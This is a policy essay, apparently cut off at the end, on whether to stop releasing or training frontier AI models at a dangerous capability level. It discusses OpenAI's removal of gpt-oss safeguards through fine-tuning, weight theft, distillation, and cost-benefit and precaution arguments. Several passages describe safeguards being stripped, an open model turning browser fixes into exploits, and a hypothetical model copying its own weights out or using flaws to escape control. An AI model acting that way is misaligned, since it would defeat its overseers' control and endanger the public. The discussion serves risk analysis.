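In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, after trying to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. That budget would pay for undoing Maiwald and colleagues' filter more than ten thousand times. The attacker could not, however, train a comparable model from scratch.

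Acting as this attacker, the team cut refusals to nearly 0% with little loss of ability on general tests. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cyberattacks. The biology version improved a good deal, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the in-house biology tests, but the two were about level on tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. The cyber version barely improved. It failed every attack on a simulated network without hints, mostly because of poor time management and tool use, and extra training in hacking did not fix this.

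OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level of its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High either, even after this training. Another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests, so OpenAI considered the added risk small and released the weights.

This was a careful way to decide about a release, and other developers would do well to copy it. But the argument for releasing gpt-oss was that it lacked the dangerous ability even with its safeguards removed. A developer with a model at level C can't make that argument and would have to rely on the safeguards, which Wallace and colleagues showed they could remove.

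The test was also a forecast of what people would be able to do with the same weights years later. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, including limited training data, simple tools and no attempt to put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can take as long as they need to address each of these. If OpenAI had underestimated what one of its closed models could do, it could have added restrictions or taken the model offline, but it can't do either to copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

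### How soon comparable models follow

A permanent release might still make little difference if someone else would soon have released an equally capable model. Several organisations have measured how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own set of tests, and AISI looked only at cyberattacks.

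| Who measured | What they measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Single cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

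AISI had measured a lag in cyber ability of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. The other figures don't show a clear trend. Epoch's estimate for general ability was around 3 months in October 2025, slightly less than it is now.

The actual lags may be longer than these estimates. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is true of Epoch's index, its four-month lag would be closer to eight months, about what CAISI found for DeepSeek. The lag may also be longer for the most dangerous abilities. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A joint British and American evaluation later found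 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the best open model at cyberattacks but still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

A lag of about six months would limit the harm that a single release adds. Suppose criminals with an open C-level model would cause ten serious break-ins a month, and a second developer will publish an equally capable model in six months whatever the first one does. The first release then adds sixty break-ins, because after six months the criminals would have had an equivalent model anyway. If nobody else is going to publish one, the first release keeps adding ten break-ins a month until defenders can stop them.

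So the lag is a reason to doubt that one company achieves much by holding back alone, but it is a poor argument against a rule that covers everyone, because comparable models only follow if other developers are free to release them. Judging each release by the risk it adds also lets small increases accumulate. If ten developers in turn publish models that are each slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, but together they may have made a level C model available to any criminal. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider the total risk as well as the added risk. OpenAI gave added risk more weight in its decision on gpt-oss than in its earlier releases.

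### Where the danger fades and where it lasts

When other open models catch up, the first release adds less to the total danger, but that total falls only if defences improve.

In cybersecurity, defences often catch up with a released model. A flaw that a model finds today is useless to an attacker once everyone has installed the fix, and a published model does not get better at finding flaws unless somebody improves it. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards. A C-level model released today might therefore be a serious threat for a year or two and a minor one after that, even though the copies would still work.

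The repairs take time to reach people's computers, though. In a report of 29 October 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers describe giving the open model GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet gone out to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can thus use a fix to find the flaw before the fix protects anyone. Some machines, such as old hospital equipment, may never get the fix.

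Biology is a harder case because publishing a correction doesn't stop a method for growing a pathogen or making it more infectious from working. Vaccines, better surveillance and stricter control of laboratory supplies can all reduce the danger, but they take much longer to put in place than a software update, and they may not cover a pathogen that nobody expected. If an open model gave many people a workable way to cause a pandemic, the danger could outlast the model by decades.

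This worry only applies to what a model adds to existing sources. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model probably helps little where dangerous information is easy to search for. A model that guides a beginner through the laboratory work and explains why an experiment failed could help much more. In biology, keeping the weights closed limits how many people learn something dangerous, but those who have learned the skills keep them even after the company switches the model off.

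### Why this supports a stop on release

The evidence is strong enough to justify a rule against publishing the weights of a model at level C, whatever safeguards the developer has built in. Nobody can recall published copies, and an attacker with the right data could cheaply remove the best safeguard tested so far. This conclusion could change if researchers found a safeguard that stayed expensive to remove. Until then, a rule that allowed release with "adequate" built-in safeguards would mostly encourage developers to claim more for their safeguards than the tests support.

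How long the rule should last depends on the danger. For cyberattacks, it could end once independent assessors found that defenders had repaired most of the vulnerabilities such a model can exploit. The stop would still be unconditional for the developer. For a model that could guide a beginner to a pandemic pathogen, it is hard to say what would make release acceptable.

None of this is a reason to forbid training the model. A developer that keeps the weights of a C-level model to itself can still restrict it, switch it off or delete every copy, and it can publish the weights later if the danger passes. Waiting means some months without open weights and the loss of whatever defenders and researchers would have done with them in that time, but a release made too early can't be undone. However, the developer can restrict or delete the model only while it holds the only copies. If someone steals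 the weights, recalling them is as impossible as if the developer had published them, and a rule against release would have come too late to help.

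## Whether theft of model weights can be prevented or undone

The argument about irreversibility applies to training a model as well as releasing it, because someone could steal the weights once they exist. The only certain protection against theft is not to train the model.

### From release back to training

The inference is valid, but it is weaker than the argument about release, because publishing weights is certain to put copies in other people's hands, while theft might never happen. The probability of theft depends on how well the developer guards the file and how much somebody wants it. If that probability were one in a million a year, few people would give up a useful model because of it.

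Theft also puts a model in fewer hands than publication does, at least at first. Any criminal group can download a published model, but a stolen one starts with a single thief, perhaps a foreign intelligence service that does not want to share it. However, theft gives defenders no copy to study, and they may never learn that it happened. The thief can also publish the model later or lose it to somebody else.

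A rule based on this argument has a timing problem. Both versions of the invented rule take effect when a model reaches level C, and by then its weights already exist. Ending training and use closes some routes to the weights file, but someone could still steal it. A stop meant to prevent theft would have to halt training below level C or require the developer to delete the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

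The likelihood of theft depends on who attempts it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff, planting spies as job candidates and staging an armed break-in. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers each should stop.

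| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login; basic encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled staff | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
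| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Limiting how fast data can leave helps because the weights of a leading model are such large files. If the weights took up two terabytes and the hardware let out one megabyte a second, copying all of them would take about 23 days, which would give guards time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

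Even SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, does not guarantee that model weights are safe from theft. RAND defines systems at the first four levels as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible". Its researchers thought off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Developers would need new hardware, probably with help from national security agencies, and some changes could take years. But the researchers deliberately left out measures that would require novel research. If they are right, reaching SL5 is a large engineering project that doesn't depend on solving a scientific problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first version of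 a standard for AI data centres at SL5.

The experts agreed much less about the top two levels than about the bottom two. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, even a perfect implementation of SL5 would not protect a model from such an operation.

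### How well developers guard their weights

Developers do not publicly state which of these levels they meet, according to *Security*, an undated talk on the FAR.AI website about protecting data centres and weights. The most recent outside assessments are the security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that the Financial Times described in December 2026. The reviews placed both companies at or just below level three, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) also reported that the companies' protections were insufficient against state-backed attackers.

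EconoTimes doesn't name the reviewers or describe their methods, so the rating calls for some caution. If it is right, the two companies can probably keep out most criminals but can't rely on keeping out an intelligence service. The weights of GPT-6 Astra, which seems to meet the description of level C, may therefore be behind defences designed to stop criminals and disloyal staff.

Both companies are trying to improve. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes them recruiting from American intelligence agencies, and RAND expects an SL4 security team to have this sort of experience. Anthropic also delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks (Associated Press, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied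 with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). This is a conditional stop on training, the stage at which a rule against theft would have to apply. But Johnson describes the aim as stronger safeguards against unauthorised hacking, which could mean either hacking by Anthropic's models or theft of their weights.

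In its written policy, Meta makes a weaker promise about theft for models at its highest risk level, Critical, than for those one level below, High. It promises tighter access controls and security protections to prevent theft of a High model's weights, but promises to prevent theft of a Critical model's weights only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta could keep the promise for Critical models while leaving out a protection against foreign states because it cost too much.

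Meta requires validated safeguards before it continues developing a Critical model, and a strict reader could count the security of the weights among them. But its specific commitment on theft allows commercial considerations to limit that security. A company at RAND's SL5 instead puts security well ahead of keeping the model available, even if staff then have to wait to fix a serious fault.

### What the record of thefts shows

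Few cases are publicly known. By 2024 RAND counted one, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Also in 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That case shows the danger from insiders, but trade secrets can be much easier to steal than a file of several terabytes.

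In letters dated 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights. He also asked what the companies were doing to prevent such thefts. Alper notes in the Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that the public knows of only a few cases in which malicious actors stole weights. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

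This short list is weak evidence that thefts are rare. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A state that has stolen a model has good reason to keep quiet, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to tell its customers. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches despite investing heavily in security.

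But a lack of reports isn't evidence of secret thefts either. States may have made little effort to steal earlier models because the models were less useful to them or because they could get much of the same ability more cheaply. If most thefts would stay secret, a lack of reports should only slightly lower an estimate of the chance that one has happened. To use invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen a leading model, and a 20% chance that the public would have heard about it if so. Hearing nothing should lower the 30% estimate only to about 26%. Someone who starts at 5% should end at about 4%.

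### Distillation

One of those cheaper ways is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A company sends a more capable model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Some of the first model's ability passes to the second, although the weights never leave the developer's servers. Developers also use distillation legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models.

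In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and sent requests through intermediaries that hid where they came from. Anthropic had already reported 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare.

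Some of the accused companies publish their models' weights. The three agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its open model Kimi K3. Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Distillation can therefore turn part of a closed model's ability into open weights that nobody can recall, even if the closed model's own weights are never stolen.

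It is less clear how much capability distillation transfers. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Both are American bodies judging a rival country's industry, so their claims call for some caution. Amodei, who wants a ban on large-scale distillation, thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones but not level with them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also says the copies lack the originals' full capabilities. Kimi K3's results on cyberattacks are consistent with this,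 since they are well behind those of the leading American models.

A developer also has a better chance of interrupting distillation than theft. It can look for accounts that run nonstop, check who owns them, and give suspected distillers altered answers or a weaker model. These measures can slow the next distillation campaign, but they don't remove what a competitor has already learned. A thief with the weights can ask the model unlimited questions on private machines, including questions about abilities the developer never offered to customers.

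Unlike theft, distillation is a reason only against selling access to a level C model, not against training one. It requires a model that answers outsiders' questions, so a developer can prevent it by keeping the model in-house, or limit it by withholding the dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra. Distillation also makes theft matter less, because a competitor that can get most of a model's ability through a subscription gains less from stealing the rest.

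### How the chance of theft adds up

Even a small yearly chance of theft grows over a model's lifetime. If the chance is *p* each year, and one year's result doesn't affect the next, then the chance of at least one theft in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a developer had a 5% chance each year of having a model's weights stolen (an invented figure), the chance of theft over three years would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If five developers each kept such a model for three years, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one had its weights stolen would be about 54%. A single company could therefore regard its own risk as tolerable while the total risk was too high for a government to accept.

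Deleting the weights early reduces the chance of theft, as does shortening the period in which a stolen copy would be dangerous, for example by repairing the software flaws that the model can exploit. The two measures have different effects on how long a thief can expect to hold a dangerous copy. The table assumes that any theft happens halfway through a year, and counts the danger from the end of training.

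| What happens to the model | Chance of a theft while the copy is dangerous | Average time a thief holds a dangerous copy |
|---|---|---|
| Kept for three years, dangerous for three | 14% | 2.6 months |
| Deleted after one year, dangerous for three | 5% | 1.5 months |
| Kept for three years, dangerous for one | 5% | 0.3 months |

The average time includes the many cases in which nobody steals the model. Deleting the model after one year cuts the chance of theft by almost two thirds but the average time by less than half, because it prevents only the later thefts, which would have given the thief the least time with a dangerous model. Faster repairs also shorten the time a thief can benefit from an early theft. Early deletion would matter more for biological dangers, which are harder to repair.

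Deleting a model also leaves behind the knowledge of how to make it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across source code, documents and people's memories, and that a short conversation can reveal some of it. A developer that has deleted a level C model can probably train another, and a spy who learned the method may be able to do the same with enough chips and data.

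The real yearly chance could be far above or below 5%. RAND's experts scored how feasible each method of attack was for different attackers, but they judged single operations against an average technology company, and those scores don't convert into a yearly chance of theft. The years may not be independent either. If a developer's defences hold in the first year because they are good, they will probably hold in the second, and the true total will be lower than the formula gives. The total will be higher if attackers improve faster than defences.

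### Whether better security is enough

Many people would take this as a reason to guard weights better rather than not to create them. If better security cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 0.1%, the chance over three years would fall from 14% to about 0.3%. A rule could then allow training once the developer reached a specified level of security, so the threat of theft would support only a conditional stop.

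This reply is convincing if the security is in place first. But OpenAI already had Astra when the December reviews put its security at about SL3. A promise to reach SL5 in a few years does not protect weights that a state could steal this year. To be useful, the condition has to require the developer to have the protection in place before training reaches C.

A model is also harder to protect while people are using it. RAND's plan for SL5 keeps the weights on an isolated network except during production use, and its researchers say that serving customers at that level would need more research and development. A developer might therefore be able to store a level C model safely long before it could safely sell access to it, and until then it would lack much of the commercial reason for training the model.

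Somebody also has to check that the security works. A government agency could test it by trying to steal the weights, which would provide far better evidence than the developer's assurance. But if one team fails, that doesn't show that another state would fail, especially since RAND expects the most capable attackers to have methods that defenders don't yet know about.

Some threats could also bypass security designed to stop foreign spies. RAND warns that a company will find it much harder to protect its weights in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets, and it lists a military takeover as one possible method of attack. A model that could break out of its test environment might also copy its own weights to an outside computer.

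The conditional version of the invented rule requires a developer to have "secured the weights against theft by a foreign state". If the December reviews are right, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could meet that condition, so for now the conditional rule would stop them as completely as the unconditional one. The two rules would differ once a developer could show that its weights were safe from foreign states. After that, the threat of theft would justify the stop only to someone who thinks even the small remaining chance of irreversible loss is too high.

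## How much irreversibility should count in the decision

Nobody can recall model weights that a developer has published or a thief has copied, but this doesn't settle how much irreversibility should count. People often make irreversible choices, such as having a child or demolishing a building, and many of them are good. Economists have shown that irreversibility is a reason to delay a choice when people will learn something useful by waiting.

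### Option value

The idea goes back to two papers on the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop natural land when nobody knows how much people will later value it. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, independently studied a similar problem. If a government floods a valley to make electricity and people later decide they would rather have the valley, it can't bring the valley back. But if it leaves the valley alone, it can still build the dam later if people come to want the electricity more.

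Waiting therefore has a benefit that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out, because the government can act on what it learns. Building the dam now is justified only if it is better on average than waiting to decide. Even someone who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average result should count the benefit of waiting.

Economists often use the term "quasi-option value", which OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only if there is uncertainty and an opportunity to learn more.

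The reasoning is simplest for yes-or-no choices. When the choice is one of degree, such as how much land to develop or how large a model to train, the prospect of learning more does not always favour committing less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research organisation Resources for the Future, finds that it favours a smaller commitment in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. A rule that ends work once AI reaches a certain capability level is close to a yes-or-no choice, so the simple version of the reasoning is a reasonable guide to it.

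### A worked example

Suppose a developer has built a system that has a 0.9 probability of being safe. Using a safe system gains 10, and using an unsafe one causes an irreversible loss of 60. If the developer waits, the gain from a safe system falls to 8 because the benefits come later, but there is time for a test that catches an unsafe system with probability *d* and never flags a safe one. If the system fails the test, the developer abandons it. All these figures are invented.

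| Choice | Result if the system is safe | Average result if it is unsafe | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 10 | −60 | 3 |
| Wait, test, and go ahead after a pass | 8 | −60 × (1 − *d*) | 1.2 + 6*d* |
| Never go ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average for going ahead is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. The average for waiting is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 60 × (1 − *d*) = 1.2 + 6*d*, where *d* is the share of unsafe systems that the test catches. Waiting is better than going ahead if *d* is greater than 0.3. If the test catches half of all unsafe systems, waiting averages 4.2, so going ahead would be a mistake even though it would still be better than doing nothing.

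Waiting is worthwhile here because the harm would be irreversible. If the developer could withdraw an unsafe system after losing only 10, going ahead would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Waiting would be worth at most 7.2, even with a perfect test, so the developer should start using the system and withdraw it if it proves unsafe.

The result also depends on how accurate and how safe the test is. If the test wrongly rejected a quarter of safe systems, *d* would have to be above 0.6 for waiting to be the better choice. The same threshold would apply if an unsafe system had an even chance of causing the full loss during the test. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a test can do real damage.

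### When there is nothing to learn

People who want an unconditional stop usually argue both that the harm is irreversible and that nobody can verify the safeguards. These arguments conflict in one respect. Irreversibility is a reason to delay when somebody can learn something during the delay. If no test can tell a safe system from an unsafe one, *d* is zero and the option value disappears. Waiting is then worth 1.2, compared with 3 for going ahead, because the developer loses some of the gain by delaying and learns nothing.

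With waiting ruled out, the choice is between going ahead and never going ahead. If the loss from an unsafe system is *L*, going ahead is worth 9 − 0.1*L*, so never going ahead is better only if *L* exceeds 90. At a loss of 60, someone who thinks all tests are useless should go ahead, even though the loss is irreversible. The case for a permanent stop therefore has to rest on the expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by its probability.

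This conflict is less severe if "unverifiable" means only that no test can prove a system safe. A test that catches half of all unsafe systems can't prove that the ones it passes are safe. In the example, a system that passed would still have about a 5% chance of being unsafe, but the test would have been well worth waiting for. Advocates run into difficulty when they also claim that test results carry no information, because any support for that claim weakens their case for a temporary stop.

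Someone can also hold that tests are useless today but might improve. Suppose there is a 50% chance that research during the delay will produce a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems, and that the developer will go ahead without a test if the research fails. Waiting is then worth 1.2 + 6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 3.6, which is better than going ahead now. Irreversibility and the lack of a good test do reinforce each other here, but they support a stop that is reviewed when the research comes in.

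Delay can also help even if nothing is learned. If defenders used the time to repair software flaws and cut the loss from an unsafe system from 60 to 40, waiting would be worth 3.2 even with *d* at zero. For a model at level C, time for repairs may be a better reason to delay than the chance to learn more.

The decision changes when the possible loss is very large. If *L* is 600, going ahead at once has an average result of −51, and going ahead after a passed test is worthwhile only if *d* is above 0.88. With a weaker test, the developer should not use the system even if it passes. In this example, a permanent ban is still no better than a stop that somebody can review, because the reviewers can refuse every time. A permanent ban is better only if the reviewers are likely to approve a system they should refuse, perhaps because a company or a government is pressing them. The case for a permanent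 ban over waiting for far better evidence therefore depends mostly on whether people will judge that evidence honestly.

### Sunstein's two principles

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has tried to turn this reasoning into rules for regulators. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes one principle for irreversible harm and another for catastrophic harm.

Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should accept some losses now to keep an "option" to prevent it later. For example, keeping a model's weights on the developer's servers means giving up some benefits for a time, but society can still decide against release. The losses can outweigh the option's value, as they do in the waiting example when the test catches fewer than 30% of unsafe systems. An option also has to leave a later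 choice open, so a ban that nobody could lift would not qualify.

Under Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gives two reasons: people underestimate how much a catastrophic loss adds to the expected loss, and a risk with a known probability differs from one with an unknown probability. Neither reason depends on anyone learning more later, so this principle better supports a permanent stop.

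Sunstein later came to think that "irreversible" needed a clearer meaning. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs forwards. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) had already made the same point. Both papers distinguish two ideas that people may have in mind. One is option value, and the other is that some things are unique and cannot be replaced once lost.

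A cyberattack shows why it helps to separate harms that can't be undone from losses that can't be replaced. If criminals use a model to wipe a hospital's computers, nobody can undo the attack, but the hospital can buy new computers and restore its records. If a patient dies because of the attack, no payment replaces the patient. When a loss is irreplaceable, that is a good reason to regard it as very large, which means a higher *L* in the worked example. Anyone who raises *L* for this reason and then treats irreversibility as a separate argument against going ahead is counting it twice.

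### Whether precaution forbids every course

Sunstein is also one of the best-known critics of precaution. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. He objects to strong versions, which forbid any action that might cause serious harm until somebody has shown it to be safe. Regulation and inaction can also cause serious harm, so a strong version forbids every option.

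A ban on level C models could violate the strong version in this way. Defenders would lose a tool for finding flaws, and criminals might find the same flaws by other means and use them against a power grid. Nobody can show that this won't happen, so a rule that requires showing that an action is safe would forbid the ban as well as the models.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, describes two criticisms of the principle. Critics consider its weak versions trivial, because nobody claims that precaution requires certainty, and its strong versions incoherent, because precautionary rules can themselves do harm.

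The objection is serious for any argument that goes straight from "nobody can put an upper limit on the risk" to "stop", because nobody can put a firm upper limit on the harm from a ban either. Advocates of a stop can reply that the two dangers are not equal, for example because there is a specific and plausible route from an uncontrolled system to human extinction and no comparable route from a ban. That is a good reply if they can support it, but it abandons the claim that irreversible harm makes comparison unnecessary, since they now have to say why the harm from going ahead is worse or more likely than the harm from stopping.

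### Lives lost during a delay

A government can lift a stop, but it can't bring back anyone who died in the meantime whom the technology would have saved. Such deaths are central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. He compares AI development to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play that game is safe.

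His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes that people alive today have on average 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

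(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if *x* is below about 97%.

The 97% limit comes almost entirely from the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a successful launch extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But a reader who doubts that superintelligence would soon abolish ageing has little reason to trust the 97%.

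Launching now and never launching are not the only choices, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk over time. Call the starting risk *p*₀, the rate at which research reduces it *r*, the yearly death rate before the launch *m*₀ and the death rate afterwards *m*₁. The delay that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

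or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and a starting risk of 50%, the results are as follows.

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Under the formula, launching immediately is the best choice at a 50% risk of killing everyone when research makes almost no progress. As in the worked example with *d* at zero, waiting has a downside and no benefit. In Bostrom's model, never launching is best only if the starting risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing. Both calculations count against a temporary stop when nobody can make or recognise progress on safety.

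Bostrom expects the fastest progress once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours reaching that stage quickly and then, if necessary, pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. This is an argument for stopping use and against stopping training. It assumes that the developer can keep the system secure while studying it, and the December security reviews give reason to doubt that.

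Bostrom also models repeated testing in which each test is weak. A system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance stayed at 80%, the system would almost never pass five tests in a row. At 20% it would pass all five about a third of the time, and at 10% about 59% of the time. Such tests can expose a terrible system, but they are poor at separating a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still improve the average outcome in the model, because the developer launches sooner after passes and later after failures. Their value depends on whether decision-makers act on the results.

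Delaying a model at level C would do much less harm than delaying superintelligence, because a model that is good at finding software flaws would not end ageing. Anyone weighing a stop at C should count as losses only the benefits, including lives saved, that weaker or safer models could not provide. Some of the 170,000 daily deaths might count if the model were also unusually good at medical research, but most would not.

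### The reply that extinction ends all later choices

The calculations in Bostrom's 2026 paper count only people who are already alive. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom reasons that older people have more to gain from an early launch because they have less time to wait. Haggstrom, who is 58, worries instead that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. His reading is a little unfair, since Bostrom recommends being ready to pause near the end and denies that his analysis supports any particular policy. But Bostrom's models favour launching at risks that most people would refuse to take with their families' lives.

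*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only existing people, but Bostrom wrote in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". His earlier work shows how much this choice matters. Bostrom (2003) began *Astronomical Waste* with the losses from delay. If people could one day settle the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, each second of delay would, by his most cautious estimate, lose the chance of more than ten trillion human lives.

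Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed to anyone who counts possible future people equally. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses up very little of the time available. If people could use those resources for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose about 1% of the total. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about the same amount. Bostrom therefore judged that a reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. On this view, even a tiny reduction in risk would justify stopping for fifty years.

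A simpler reply, which doesn't rely on distant galaxies, is that a society that delays can still build the technology later, but nobody survives extinction to make another choice. A person who dies during the delay also loses every later choice, so delay also does harm. But other people remain, and they can still decide to go ahead or use what they have learned to do it more safely. Anyone who cares whether there are people in the next century, as most parents and most governments do, has a reason to accept a longer delay than Bostrom's 2026 figures suggest.

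The extinction argument is a strong reply to a proposal to launch superintelligence at a 50% risk, but it is much weaker when applied to a model at level C. A cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage is a catastrophe by Karnofsky's measure, and it might kill people, but society would survive to repair its systems and change its rules. To use the extinction argument at level C, advocates have to show a plausible route from finding software flaws to human extinction, for example through a model that uses the flaws to escape control.

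The reply also doesn't support a permanent ban. The 2003 paper defines an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If superintelligence is necessary for most of what humanity could achieve, a permanent ban would be a disaster of the second kind. The argument for waiting a very long time for safety therefore holds only if the wait can end.

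### Bans that outlast their reasons

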